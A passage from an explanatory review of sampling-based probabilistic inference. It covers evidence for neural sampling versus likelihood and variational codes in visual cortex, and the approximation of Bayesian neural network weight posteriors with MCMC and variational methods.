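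*Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) argues that much of the variability in behaviour comes from approximate inference and not from noise in the brain. The repeated sequences are also relevant to this argument. A fixed approximation can't easily explain the random two-thirds of the shortfall, but one based on a few random samples can, as with people's varying probability judgements.

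Drugowitsch and colleagues mention sampling as one possible cause, citing the line experiment, but they also suggest two others. Memory for the running total might become noisier over time, or the brain might be unable to fully process patterns that arrive in quick succession. They propose varying the speed of presentation to separate these two. Faster sequences should make choices more consistent if memory is the problem and less consistent if processing is. Sampling would also make choices less consistent at higher speeds, because people would have time for fewer samples per pattern. The experiment could therefore provide evidence against sampling, but it couldn't distinguish sampling from a general limit on processing speed.

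## Activity in the visual cortex: samples, likelihoods or parameters

Behaviour alone has not settled whether people sample, so neuroscientists have looked for samples in the brain. Most of this work concerns the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. A typical V1 neuron responds best to an edge at a particular angle within a small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. The number of spikes (brief electrical pulses) it fires in response to the same picture varies from one viewing to the next. If the cortex draws samples, this variation could represent uncertainty, though neuroscientists have often treated it as a nuisance.

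### Three accounts of what neurons encode

Hoyer and Hyvärinen suggested in 2002 that neurons' variable responses are Monte Carlo samples from a posterior. Orbán, Berkes and colleagues developed this idea, known as neural sampling, in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*. In their model, each neuron stands for a visual feature, such as an edge at one angle and place. Its voltage at any moment represents a possible strength of that feature, and the voltages of the whole population make up one draw from the posterior over combinations of features. A neuron's voltage loses most of its autocorrelation within about 20 milliseconds, so the model treats voltages at least that far apart as independent. A tenth of a second then gives five draws, whose average typically misses the posterior mean by 0.45 posterior standard deviations. A second gives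 50 draws and reduces the typical error to 0.14 standard deviations.

Ma and colleagues proposed in 2006 that the activity encodes a likelihood function instead. This is called a probabilistic population code. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-based Bayesian inference in recurrent circuits of stochastic spiking neurons*, give a simple version, in which neuron j responds most to its preferred angle θⱼ, its average response falls off as a bell curve of width a, and its spike counts are Poisson (random counts whose variance equals their mean). If the preferred angles evenly cover the range, spike counts r₁, r₂, … give each possible angle s the log likelihood

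log p(r | s) = −Σ rⱼ (s − θⱼ)² / (2a²) + constant

As a function of s, this is a bell curve centred on the average preferred angle of the spikes, with a variance of a² divided by the number of spikes. If the width a is 20°, 25 spikes that average 45° give a standard deviation of 4°. The whole curve is available as soon as the spikes are. Two sources of evidence can be combined by adding their spikes. Adding 75 spikes centred on 49° gives 100 spikes centred on 48°, with a standard deviation of 2°. A longer look can therefore improve the estimate by adding evidence, but no approximation has to converge.

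In variational accounts, activity encodes the parameters of a fitted distribution, such as its mean and variance. Friston and Kiebel (2009), in *Cortical circuits for perceptual inference*, treat perception as an optimisation problem in which neurons pass messages until an internal model explains the sensory input. In predictive coding, the best-known version, some neurons carry predictions and others carry the differences between predictions and input.

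Suppose a feature's strength u has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the image supplies a reading of 2 with a noise variance of 0.25. A neuron encoding the estimate m can change it at the rate

4(2 − m) − m

The first term is the prediction error, weighted by the precision of the reading, and the second pulls the estimate towards the prior mean. The two terms cancel at m = 1.6, the exact posterior mean, and the posterior variance is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. The estimate approaches 1.6 exponentially, and once it has converged, more time doesn't change it, as with any variational fit.

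Adding noise of the right size to the same equation turns it into Langevin sampling. The neuron's voltage then fluctuates around 1.6 with a variance of 0.2. The two accounts can share most of their circuitry, so finding neurons that signal prediction errors would not rule out sampling. *The Hamiltonian Brain* (Aitchison and Lengyel, 2016) suggests that such neurons could supply the input to its sampling circuit.

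### Variability that falls as the picture gets clearer

In the model of Orbán and colleagues, an image is a combination of features multiplied by an overall contrast, plus noise. For the single feature above, the posterior variance is 1/(1 + 4z²) when the contrast z is known. With no image, the variance equals the prior variance of 1.

| Contrast | Average response to a feature of strength 2 | Variance across repeats of one picture | Variance of average responses across pictures |
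|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

A sampler's responses should therefore vary less when a picture appears, and less still as its contrast rises. Rotating the picture changes which feature is present but not how clearly it shows, so rotation should change the average responses much more than their variability.

Recordings from anaesthetised cats and awake macaques showed all of these effects. The usual measure of variability is the Fano factor, the variance of a neuron's spike count divided by its mean. In macaques it fell at stimulus onset and with higher contrast, even after average spike counts were matched. It stayed constant across orientations. Orbán and colleagues set most of the model's parameters from natural images, tuned only three to neural data, and used the same values for every comparison.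 The results are evidence against the simplest population codes, in which the variance is a fixed multiple of the mean.

When a picture appeared, the variance of neural activity fell by less than a factor of two, whereas confidence can change by orders of magnitude. One proposed explanation for this difference is nonlinear effects in higher levels of visual processing. Changing the picture's contrast also changes how strongly it drives the neuron, so the effect of uncertainty is hard to isolate.

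Festa, Aschner and colleagues (2021), in *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics*, avoided the second problem by changing the image only outside the receptive field. In their model, a neuron's input is roughly the strength of its feature times a global factor such as contrast. If the input is 10 and the global factor is between 1 and 2, the feature's strength is between 5 and 10. If the surrounding image shows that the factor is between 4 and 5, the strength must be between 2 and 2.5, so the surround has narrowed the posterior without changing the input at the centre.

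They compared small image patches with large ones in recordings of 261 neurons from anaesthetised macaques. The Fano factor averaged 1.22 for small patches and 1.15 for large ones. It changed significantly in 127 neurons, and in 91% of those it was lower for the large patch. They also varied the patch size while recording 86 neurons in an awake macaque, because the small patches might not have filled some receptive fields. The Fano factor fell by 19% as the patch grew to fill the receptive field and by another 6% as it grew to twice that size. It was also 26% lower for patches larger than the receptive field than for smaller ones that evoked the same number of spikes.

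The model predicted a much stronger effect of the surround than was observed. Festa and colleagues suggest that other sources of uncertainty in V1 partly mask the effect. Their evidence that the variability is tuned specifically to natural images is also limited, because a model trained on white noise made qualitatively similar predictions. The predictions depend on treating images as local features multiplied by a global factor.

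Circuits could also produce these changes without sampling. Divisive normalisation, a common operation in the cortex, divides each neuron's response by the pooled activity of many neurons. Festa and colleagues regard it as how V1 carries out the inference, but a circuit that normalised its responses for another reason could also reduce their variability. Festa and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Hénaff and colleagues that only fluctuations in a neuron's gain (its overall responsiveness) encode uncertainty, and that the rest of the variability is noise.

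### Activity in the dark

The last two columns of the table add up to 1 for every contrast. If the internal model is accurate, the posteriors for all the pictures an animal sees must average to its prior. A sampler with no picture draws from the prior, so its activity in the dark should match its average activity in the light. Brandeis University's *In dark, researchers get a glimpse of how brain sees* compares this to dimming a photograph, where the visual system depends more on what it already expects as the details fade.

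Berkes, Orban and colleagues, in *Evidence of statistically optimal inference and learning in the visual cortex*, tested the prediction on 14 awake ferrets aged 29 to 151 days. They recorded from 16 electrodes in V1 while the animals watched a film and while they sat in complete darkness. Every 2 milliseconds they noted which electrodes had picked up a spike, giving 65,536 possible patterns, and they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of patterns during the film and in the dark. In visually mature animals the divergence was less than 1.5% of the minimum number of bits needed to encode the patterns, and the match improved significantly with visual experience. The published paper, *Spontaneous cortical activity reveals hallmarks of an optimal internal model* (2011), adds that the similarity was specific to natural scenes, as moving bars and random blocks evoked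 activity less like that in the dark.

Similar firing rates don't explain the match. When the researchers shuffled each electrode's spikes in time, which keeps its rate but destroys its correlations with the others, the match became significantly worse.

This result shows that the circuit has absorbed the statistics of natural scenes, but it could do that without sampling. If neurons that often fire together strengthen their connections, activity in the dark will tend to replay common patterns. However, *Spontaneous and evoked activity patterns diverge over development* (Avitan, Pujic and colleagues, 2021) reports that in zebrafish larvae recorded between 4 and 15 days old, spontaneous and evoked patterns in the tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, became less alike with age. This doesn't refute a theory about the mammalian cortex, especially as the theory predicts a match only for the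 scenes an animal is adapted to, but it does show that the two kinds of activity don't always converge during visual development.

The review *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* points out that if activity in the dark consists of samples from the prior, it would keep the network close to states that match likely inputs, and so shorten reaction times. In sampling terms, the chain would start near probable states and need less burn-in.

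### How quickly a circuit can sample

The figure of 20 milliseconds per draw is based on how quickly voltages change, but a circuit must also make those voltages follow the right posterior. Aitchison and Lengyel simulated a circuit that does this with a form of Hamiltonian sampling. The voltages of its excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, represent the features, and its inhibitory neurons act as the momentum. Excitation drives inhibition, which suppresses the excitation after a short delay, so the activity overshoots and swings across the posterior instead of drifting around it.

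They compared this circuit with a Langevin version, which had the same noise and the same posterior but no connections of this kind. They measured how long each circuit's activity had to be averaged to be as accurate as one independent draw. The Hamiltonian circuit needed 73 milliseconds and the Langevin one 273. If the squared error keeps falling in inverse proportion to time, matching ten independent draws would take about 0.7 seconds with the Hamiltonian circuit and 2.7 with the Langevin one. Even 0.7 seconds is long compared with the tilt experiment, in which people's errors stopped falling after about 133 milliseconds.

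The swings also account for rhythms in V1. The circuit moves at the same speed whatever the picture, so it crosses a narrow posterior sooner than a wide one. In the single-feature example, with a neural time constant of 10 milliseconds, it would oscillate 36 times a second at contrast 1 and 66 times at contrast 2. Recordings from V1 show faster oscillations at higher contrast, as well as the brief surge of firing that the circuit produces when a picture appears. The model predicts the change in frequency with contrast, but its match to the general range of cortical rhythms is not a prediction, because Aitchison and Lengyel chose the time constant.

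They designed their circuit around a known algorithm and gave it simplified, linear dynamics. Echeveste and colleagues (2020) instead optimised a recurrent circuit for sampling and found that its dynamics resembled those of the cortex.

Zhang and colleagues showed how a circuit of spiking neurons could carry out Gibbs sampling. In their example, one unknown is the angle of a patch of bark and the other is the angle of the tree trunk around it. The neurons' spikes represent a draw of the bark's angle. Those spikes return through recurrent connections as input, which represents a draw of the trunk's angle, and this input influences the next spikes. Random spiking supplies the noise. To sample correctly, the connections must have the strength

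w = Λₛ / (Λ_f + Λₛ)

where Λₛ is the precision with which the trunk's angle predicts the bark's, and Λ_f is the precision of the evidence from the eyes.

This strength is also the fraction of its displacement that the chain keeps in each round, like the 81% on the ridge. If the two precisions are equal, w is 0.5 and three rounds are worth one independent draw. If the trunk predicts the bark's angle nine times as precisely as the eyes do, w is 0.9 and it takes 19 rounds to be worth one independent draw, so strong expectations slow this sampler down. The right strength also depends on the quality of the input, so the circuit would have to adjust its connections as the picture becomes clearer or dimmer. Zhang and colleagues accept that sampling is unnecessary without recurrent connections, because a single response would then encode the whole likelihood.

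Habenschuss, Jonke and Maass (2013), in *Stochastic Computations in Cortical Microcircuit Models*, proved more generally that, under mild conditions, any network of spiking neurons that is random enough converges exponentially fast from any starting state to a single long-run distribution of activity. The proof covers realistic neurons and synapses, but it doesn't show that the distribution is a useful posterior. Exponential convergence can also be slow if the rate is low, so the paper also reports simulations. In these, estimating how often single neurons were active took about as long with 5,000 neurons as with far fewer, and was fast enough for the decisions animals make.

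They also encoded the rules of Sudoku in the connections of such a network. The network quickly produced rough attempts at a solution, and its later states usually broke few or no rules.

A brain could also get more draws in the same time by using more neurons. In *Ensembles of Spiking Neurons with Noise Support Optimal Probabilistic Inference*, Legenstein and Maass (2014) represented each unknown with a group of neurons instead of a single neuron, which let the network follow rapidly changing probabilities.

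### Switching between two readings of a picture

Moving quickly within one peak of a posterior doesn't help a sampler cross to another. A drawing of a wire cube has two equally good readings, depending on which face is in front. People see one at a time, and the cube seems to flip every few seconds although the drawing never changes, an effect called perceptual multistability. A sampler would also switch between readings if its posterior had two separated peaks, whereas a variational fit with one peak would keep to one reading.

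Sampling also predicts that the share of time spent on each reading should equal its posterior probability. Suppose two independent cues each favour the same reading by three to one. An observer who samples would see that reading 75% of the time with either cue alone and 90% with both, since the odds multiply to nine to one. Orbán and colleagues cite work in which sampling accounts for specific patterns in how such percepts vary.

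The flips alone are weaker evidence of sampling, because neural fatigue is a simpler explanation. If the neurons behind the current percept gradually tire, the other percept will take over, even in a circuit that is fitting rather than sampling. The results on proportions are more informative, since fatigue gives no particular reason to expect the odds to multiply.

Slow switching would also make an observer who relies on sampling too confident in one reading after a short look. If the reading changes every three seconds on average, most half-second glances will produce draws from only one reading.

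### The same activity as samples and as parameters

Supporters of likelihood codes cite decoding studies. Graf, Kohn and colleagues (2011) recorded from V1 in anaesthetised monkeys and studied how accurately a simple network could recover a pattern's orientation from weighted sums of the neurons' responses. Each sum gave the log likelihood of one orientation, as in the formula above. Walker and colleagues (2020) decoded likelihood functions from V1 in monkeys that were making decisions. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Optimizing Experimental Design to Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (Kuo and Walker, 2026) reports that these functions predicted the animals' choices from trial to trial and reflected how uncertain the stimuli were.

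The link to choices is good evidence that the information in V1 matters for behaviour, but much weaker evidence about the form in which V1 holds it. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, use the term "readout fallacy" for the mistake of inferring the form from the importance for behaviour. A powerful enough decoder could extract a posterior from the light-sensitive cells of the eye, which contain all the visual evidence but don't do any inference.

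Kalburge and Lengyel illustrate this with an artificial network trained to combine two cues. Earlier researchers had frozen its internal layer, connected it to a new network with a third cue, and found that the combined network performed optimally. They took this as a sign that the layer encoded uncertainty. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a layer that merely copied its inputs would do equally well. They propose a stricter test, in which the posterior must be decodable from the layer but input details that don't affect the posterior must not be. The trained networks failed because they had recoded their inputs without discarding the irrelevant details. Early sensory areas normally preserve their input, so V1 might fail too, whichever account of it is correct.

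Shivkumar and colleagues identified a deeper problem in 2018, which the title of their paper, *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples*, sums up. A simplified version of the argument starts with an image that is a sum of features a₁, a₂, … with strengths u₁, u₂, …, plus noise of variance σ². The neurons draw samples of the strengths. An experimenter then shows gratings T(s) at various angles s, all with the same total energy, and asks what the activity reveals about s. With equal priors for the angles, the posterior for an image x satisfies

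log p(s | x) = x · T(s) / σ² + constant

If the average samples ūᵢ reproduce the image closely, x can be replaced by the sum of ūᵢaᵢ:

log p(s | x) ≈ Σ ūᵢ [aᵢ · T(s) / σ²] + constant

The right-hand side is a sum of the neurons' average activities, each multiplied by a fixed function of the angle, which is the form of a population code. The same neurons therefore both draw samples of the features and encode the parameters of a distribution over the angle. Which description fits depends on whether a researcher asks about the features or the angle.

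Lange, Shivkumar and colleagues (2023) traced much of the dispute to a difference in starting point. Sampling theories usually start from an internal model and try to explain how the brain could represent its posterior over the model's unknowns, whereas population-code theories usually start from a quantity in the outside world and concern how it could be recovered from neural activity. Results that support one kind of theory therefore don't necessarily count against the other.

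### Experiments that change the prior

A posterior depends on the prior, which experimenters can control, but a likelihood doesn't. If an animal learns that most lines tilt left in one context and right in another, the same line should evoke the same activity in both contexts under a likelihood code, but different activity under a posterior code.

Kuo and Walker worked out which contexts would show this most clearly. Suppose each line tilts left or right, and the animal's observation is correct 80% of the time. In context A, 80% of lines tilt left, and in context B, 80% tilt right.

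| Context | Observation | Likelihood ratio, left to right | Posterior probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 4 to 1 | 0.94 |
| A | Right | 1 to 4 | 0.50 |
| B | Left | 4 to 1 | 0.50 |
| B | Right | 1 to 4 | 0.06 |

The method trains two neural networks on the recorded activity. One decodes a likelihood, which is then combined with the known prior, and the other decodes the posterior directly. The loss for each is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. The information gap is the expected difference between the two losses.

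If the neurons encode the likelihood, the posterior decoder can't distinguish the two contexts. After a "left" observation it gives the average answer, 0.80, when the correct answer is 0.94 in one context and 0.50 in the other. If the contexts are equally common, its average penalty is 0.126 larger than the likelihood decoder's. If the neurons encode the posterior, the likelihood decoder is inaccurate only when the posterior is 0.50, because opposite observations in the two contexts can produce that activity. Its average penalty is only 0.071 larger than the posterior decoder's. Posterior codes were also harder to identify in Kuo and Walker's more realistic simulations, where the gap was up to ten times as large for likelihood codes.

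The priors must differ enough between the two contexts to have a clear effect, but not so much that the animal rarely sees the same angle in both. For faint gratings with bell-shaped priors, the best design had centres about 30° apart and standard deviations of about 20°. Heavy-tailed priors did badly because they produce hardly any cases in which different observations lead to the same posterior.

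With a single context in which all angles are equally common, the posterior is the rescaled likelihood, so the gap is zero. Kuo and Walker confirmed this on 169 recording sessions from the Allen Institute's public data. The two decoders differed by 0.0024 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.064 across sessions (p = 0.63). With so many sessions, the analysis would probably have detected an average difference of 0.015. The result doesn't show which code V1 uses, but it confirms that more data of this kind won't show it either. The study by Walker and colleagues had the same limitation.

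The closest thing to the missing experiment is a recent analysis of mice, *TAVAE* (Meszéna, Murray and colleagues, 2026). It used recordings of 15,027 V1 neurons from ten mice that had learned to lick when they saw a grating at 45° and to hold back at 135°. Over six days of testing, the experimenters moved the angle of the second grating closer and closer to 45°. On several days the neurons that responded most were not those tuned to the grating on the screen. Sometimes the activity had two peaks, one on either side of the grating's actual angle.

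A model of V1 with a prior learned from gratings at 45° and 90° reproduced this pattern. Its predictions correlated with the recorded activity at 0.78, compared with 0.53 for a model that had learned only from natural images. The 90° grating had replaced the 135° one on the second day, and the mice's errors suggest that they adapted to this change but not to later ones. The activity also shifted during the second day, roughly as expected if the mice were updating their prior.

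These results are hard to reconcile with a pure likelihood code in the recorded layers of V1. But the comparison is less clean than the one Kuo and Walker propose. The trained and untrained mice were different animals, and weeks of training may have changed how the neurons respond to the image itself. Meszéna and colleagues also considered several priors, and those based on the original gratings or on each day's new ones fitted much less well (0.54 and 0.53). Switching the same animals between two signalled contexts would avoid most of these problems.

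A clear effect of the prior would not show that neurons sample, because a fitted distribution also changes with the prior. Meszéna and colleagues leave open whether neurons sample, and their analysis compares average responses. Variability across repeated trials would be more informative. In the single-feature example at contrast 1, reducing the prior variance from 1 to 0.25 would lower the variance of a sampler's responses to the same picture from 0.20 to 0.125. Neurons that encoded a fitted mean and variance in their firing rates would change those rates, but there would be no particular reason to expect their variability to follow the posterior.

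## Uncertainty over the weights of a neural network

Researchers can program an artificial neural network to sample possible values of its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Ordinary training adjusts the weights until the network fits its training data, then keeps only the final setting. A Bayesian neural network instead has a posterior over every possible setting. The likelihood of a setting is the probability it gives to the correct training labels, and the prior for each weight is usually a normal distribution centered on zero.

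Many settings fit the data about equally well, so a prediction should average over them. For a label y and a new input x,

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/N) Σ p(y | x, wᵢ)

where D is the training data and w₁, …, w_N are draws from the posterior. Suppose two draws give a photograph a 0.99 probability of showing a cat and a third gives it 0.01. The average is 0.66. If two-thirds of such photographs do show cats, the average log of the probability given to the truth is −0.64 for the combined prediction, compared with −1.54 for a network that always gives 0.99.

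The integral has no formula, because a network's output depends on its weights in a complicated way, and even a small network has far too many weights to compute the integral on a grid. The posterior also has a huge number of separate peaks, because reordering the 16 units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged, and there are about 21 trillion possible orderings.

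The hard part is getting independent draws, as in other large problems. A hundred would be enough to estimate any predicted probability with a typical error of at most 0.05.

### A reference answer from very long chains

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) came closest to a reference answer in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the log posterior, and computed every gradient from the whole training set. Their main network was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, trained on 40,960 small colour photographs from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They also sampled the weights of the same network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and of a text network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

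For each draw, the sampler follows its simulated ball for a quarter of a full swing across the prior. With a prior variance of 1/5, that is a length of (π/2)√(1/5), or 0.702. At 0.00001 per step, it takes 70,248 steps, each of which requires a pass through all the data. The CIFAR-10 run used three chains, each of which discarded 50 draws and kept 240, so it took over 60 million passes, compared with 500 to train the network once. One draw took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU processors.

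Izmailov and colleagues never meant this as a practical method. They wanted a standard for judging cheaper ones, including three that other researchers commonly use:

- A deep ensemble trains the same network many times from different random starts and averages the predictions. Nothing in the procedure makes the networks follow the posterior, so adding more of them doesn't guarantee convergence to it.
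- Mean-field variational inference fits an independent normal curve to each weight.
- Stochastic-gradient MCMC computes each gradient from a small batch of data, here 80 photographs, which makes a step about 500 times cheaper. It also leaves out the Metropolis–Hastings test. Both shortcuts introduce a bias that running for longer at the same step size doesn't remove.

| Method | Passes through the data | Accuracy | Same top label as long chains | Total variation from long chains | Accuracy on corrupted images |
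|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long Hamiltonian chain | 20 million | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| One trained network | 500 | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 25,000 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field fit | 800 | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin | 10,000 | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian, cyclical steps | 10,000 | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |

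Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move between labels to turn one prediction into the other. The first row compares one chain with the other two, so 0.074 is about the best score we could expect from a method that uses less computation. The cyclical sampler, which alternates between large and small steps, reached 0.099 with about a two-thousandth of one chain's computation. Only the single network was further from the reference than the mean-field fit. Izmailov and colleagues write that the deep ensemble beat the basic stochastic-gradient samplers on total variation, but it did slightly worse than them in the paper's own figures.

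The reference also has errors. If half the posterior confidently favoured one label for a photograph and half favoured another, averages of 240 and 480 independent draws would typically differ by about 0.03, and by less for clearer photographs. The average gap of 0.074 suggests that successive draws were far from independent, or that the chains were sampling somewhat different distributions.

The methods rank differently on calibration. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. On CIFAR-10, the single network was very overconfident and all the other methods were somewhat underconfident. The deep ensemble and the mean-field fit were the best calibrated, although the stochastic-gradient samplers had calibration curves closer to those of the long chains. On the film reviews, a short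 chain of 80 draws was 86.6% accurate with a calibration error of 0.029.

### Agreement on predictions but not on weights

Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, for both predictions and weights. It was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. For some weights it was very large, so the chains were in different parts of the weight space.

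This matters less than it would in most statistical problems, because reordered copies of the same peak have different weights but make identical predictions. A chain that stays at one copy therefore predicts as well as one that moves between copies. With the total computation fixed, using two or three chains was only slightly better than using one.

Agreement on predictions doesn't prove that the average is right, because all three chains could have missed the same important region, as Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge. Vehtari and colleagues also found the threshold of 1.1 too lenient.

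### When sharpening the posterior helps

A year earlier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had questioned whether anyone should want an accurate posterior. They changed its sharpness with a temperature T:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and a lower T concentrates it around its peaks. For the coin with seven heads in ten tosses, T = 0.1 gives the posterior for 70 heads in 100 tosses, so the standard deviation falls from 0.131 to 0.045 without any new data.

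For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues found that the ordinary posterior (temperature T = 1) predicted worse than a single trained network, while temperatures below 0.1 gave clearly better predictions than T = 1. This cold-posterior effect is surprising because lowering the temperature to 0.1 amounts to counting the evidence ten times, which should make predictions worse if the model is right. The effect disappeared in small networks when the researchers generated the data from the model's own prior, which suggests that the fault is in the model and not in Bayes' rule.

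Data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of each picture, is one possible reason that lowering the temperature T helps. The copies contain extra information that the stated likelihood doesn't count properly. Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel's code with and without augmentation. Lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 85.5% to 89.6% with augmentation, but lowered it from 84.3% to 80.8% without. Their own long chains used no augmentation and did well at T = 1.

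Another possible cause is the way people build datasets. If a photograph is included only when several people agree on its label, that label is stronger evidence than the likelihood assumes, and cooling partly corrects for this. A poor prior could also cause the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports reproducing the effect with curation, augmentation or a poor prior alone, so augmentation can't be the only cause. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) adds that a wrong model produces the effect only when its posterior underfits the data.

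Cooling can also help when the model is entirely correct, if the approximation is mean-field. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved this for linear regression in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. On the ridge with a correlation of 0.9, the mean-field fit overstated the variance of the difference between the unknowns (0.38 instead of 0.2) and understated that of their sum. If the unknowns are the weights of a regression whose two inputs mostly had opposite signs in training, predictions for similar inputs depend on the difference. Cooling multiplies the fitted variance by T, so T = 0.53 corrects the variance of these predictions. When the prediction for an unfamiliar input depends on the sum, cooling makes the fit even more overconfident. Mean-field fits are therefore overconfident about the weights, as the usual warning says, but on average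 they are underconfident in their predictions for familiar data.

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, November 2026) compared seven approximate methods and four types of prior at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, without data augmentation. The type of prior made little difference. The cold-posterior effect was strong for mean-field fits and weaker for groups of networks that repel one another during training, which is good evidence that the approximation often contributes to the effect. But none of the seven methods was MCMC, so the experiment can't explain what Wenzel and colleagues saw, and Cheng and colleagues note that earlier sampling work found heavy-tailed priors helpful. The effect probably has several causes, so finding that cooling improves a network's predictions doesn't by itself show whether the likelihood,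 the prior or the approximation is wrong.

### Failures on corrupted images

The poor result in the last column of the table is harder to explain away, because it comes from the long chains themselves. When Izmailov and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs with noise and other corruptions, the long chain did no better than a single trained network and about eight percentage points worse than the stochastic-gradient Langevin sampler. Its confidence was still good for detecting unfamiliar pictures, and separated CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers better than the deep ensemble's did.

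They attribute this to the individual posterior draws, each of which fits the training data less well than a trained network does. Averaging the draws makes up for the worse fit on ordinary test images but not on corrupted ones. In a test on handwritten digits under heavy noise, a trained network was right nearly 60% of the time and a single posterior draw about 20%. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.001 closed the gap.

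A simple mechanism may contribute to the gap. If a pixel is black in every training picture, the data don't constrain its weights, which keep their full prior spread. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes them towards zero. Suppose the prior variance is 1/5 and noise with a variance of 1 reaches 100 such pixels. In a network sampled from the posterior, the noise adds a disturbance with a standard deviation of about 4.5 to the input of a hidden unit, whereas in the trained network it adds almost none. A narrower prior should then help, but Izmailov and colleagues couldn't close the gap by changing the prior's scale at T = 1, so this mechanism is unlikely to explain all of it.

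### Faster samplers

Recent samplers save time by starting from trained networks. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, train a deep ensemble and start one chain from each member. Their sampler moves at a constant speed, and the gradient changes only its direction. It skips the Metropolis–Hastings test and keeps its steps small enough that the resulting bias is minor. Each chain uses 120,000 gradient evaluations, compared with about 1.1 million for Stan's self-tuning Hamiltonian sampler.

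| Data | Method | Prediction error | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | Deep ensemble | 0.251 | 5.7 |
| Bike sharing | Self-tuning Hamiltonian | 0.242 | 54.0 |
| Bike sharing | Microcanonical | 0.236 | 11.1 |
| Protein | Deep ensemble | 0.742 | 12.4 |
| Protein | Self-tuning Hamiltonian | 0.703 | 165.2 |
| Protein | Microcanonical | 0.702 | 31.9 |

The samplers' times include the time spent training the ensemble. These networks had only two hidden layers of 16 units, and the ensembles had less computing time than the samplers. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) addresses the difference in computing time with a similar small network. An ensemble needed 35 networks to match a single chain of the self-tuning sampler, and it took longer to run than the chain.

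In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to small batches of data for use on larger networks. A simple version diverged on a network with 428,000 weights. The final version rescales the gradient noise and cancels any step with an unusually large numerical error. On CIFAR-10, with a network of 11.2 million weights, eight chains reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for the deep ensemble. Sampling took roughly 150 passes through the data per chain, in addition to training. An older cyclical Langevin sampler also reached 91.4%, so these results support sampling after training more than they support this particular sampler.

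Sommer and Rügamer conclude that sampling now takes about as much computation as optimisation. That is fair for producing useful draws from networks of this size, but 150 passes don't necessarily achieve what Izmailov and colleagues did with millions. The 2026 sampler's developers warn that good test scores don't necessarily show a faithful approximation to the posterior. Each prediction also requires running every stored network.

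### Variational training and language-model adapters

Mean-field fitting has also become fast enough for large networks. The best-known recent method is IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2024. It works much like Adam, the standard optimiser, but computes each gradient at weights drawn from the current fit and learns a variance for every weight as well as a mean. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) reports that it adds about 1% to the computation. In *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025), training the language model GPT-2 and a large image classifier with IVON took almost the same time as with a version of Adam and gave slightly better accuracy. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) also reports better uncertainty estimates with nearly the same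 amount of computation.

Cheng and colleagues found that IVON and an older mean-field method performed worst overall in their tests, even at their best temperatures. These results are less favourable than those of the large-scale studies partly because those studies compared IVON with one conventionally trained network, while Cheng and colleagues also compared it with groups of networks, which take more computation. Their tuning was also limited. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that IVON diverged in 14 of 20 runs on a network with 83 weights, despite an exhaustive search for good settings.

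IVON's user also controls the width of the fit by choosing a number λ, which sets how heavily the data count. Raising λ above the number of training examples narrows the fit, much as cooling does. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses λ to control how much a language model explores during reinforcement learning. The spread of the weights then provides useful variety, but does not necessarily measure the uncertainty that remains given the data.

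For the largest language models, researchers usually restrict the posterior to an adapter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model and learns a small correction to some of its weight matrices, each correction being the product of two thin matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, while a correction of rank 8 has 65,536. (Drawing several answers from a model with fixed weights is a different kind of sampling.)

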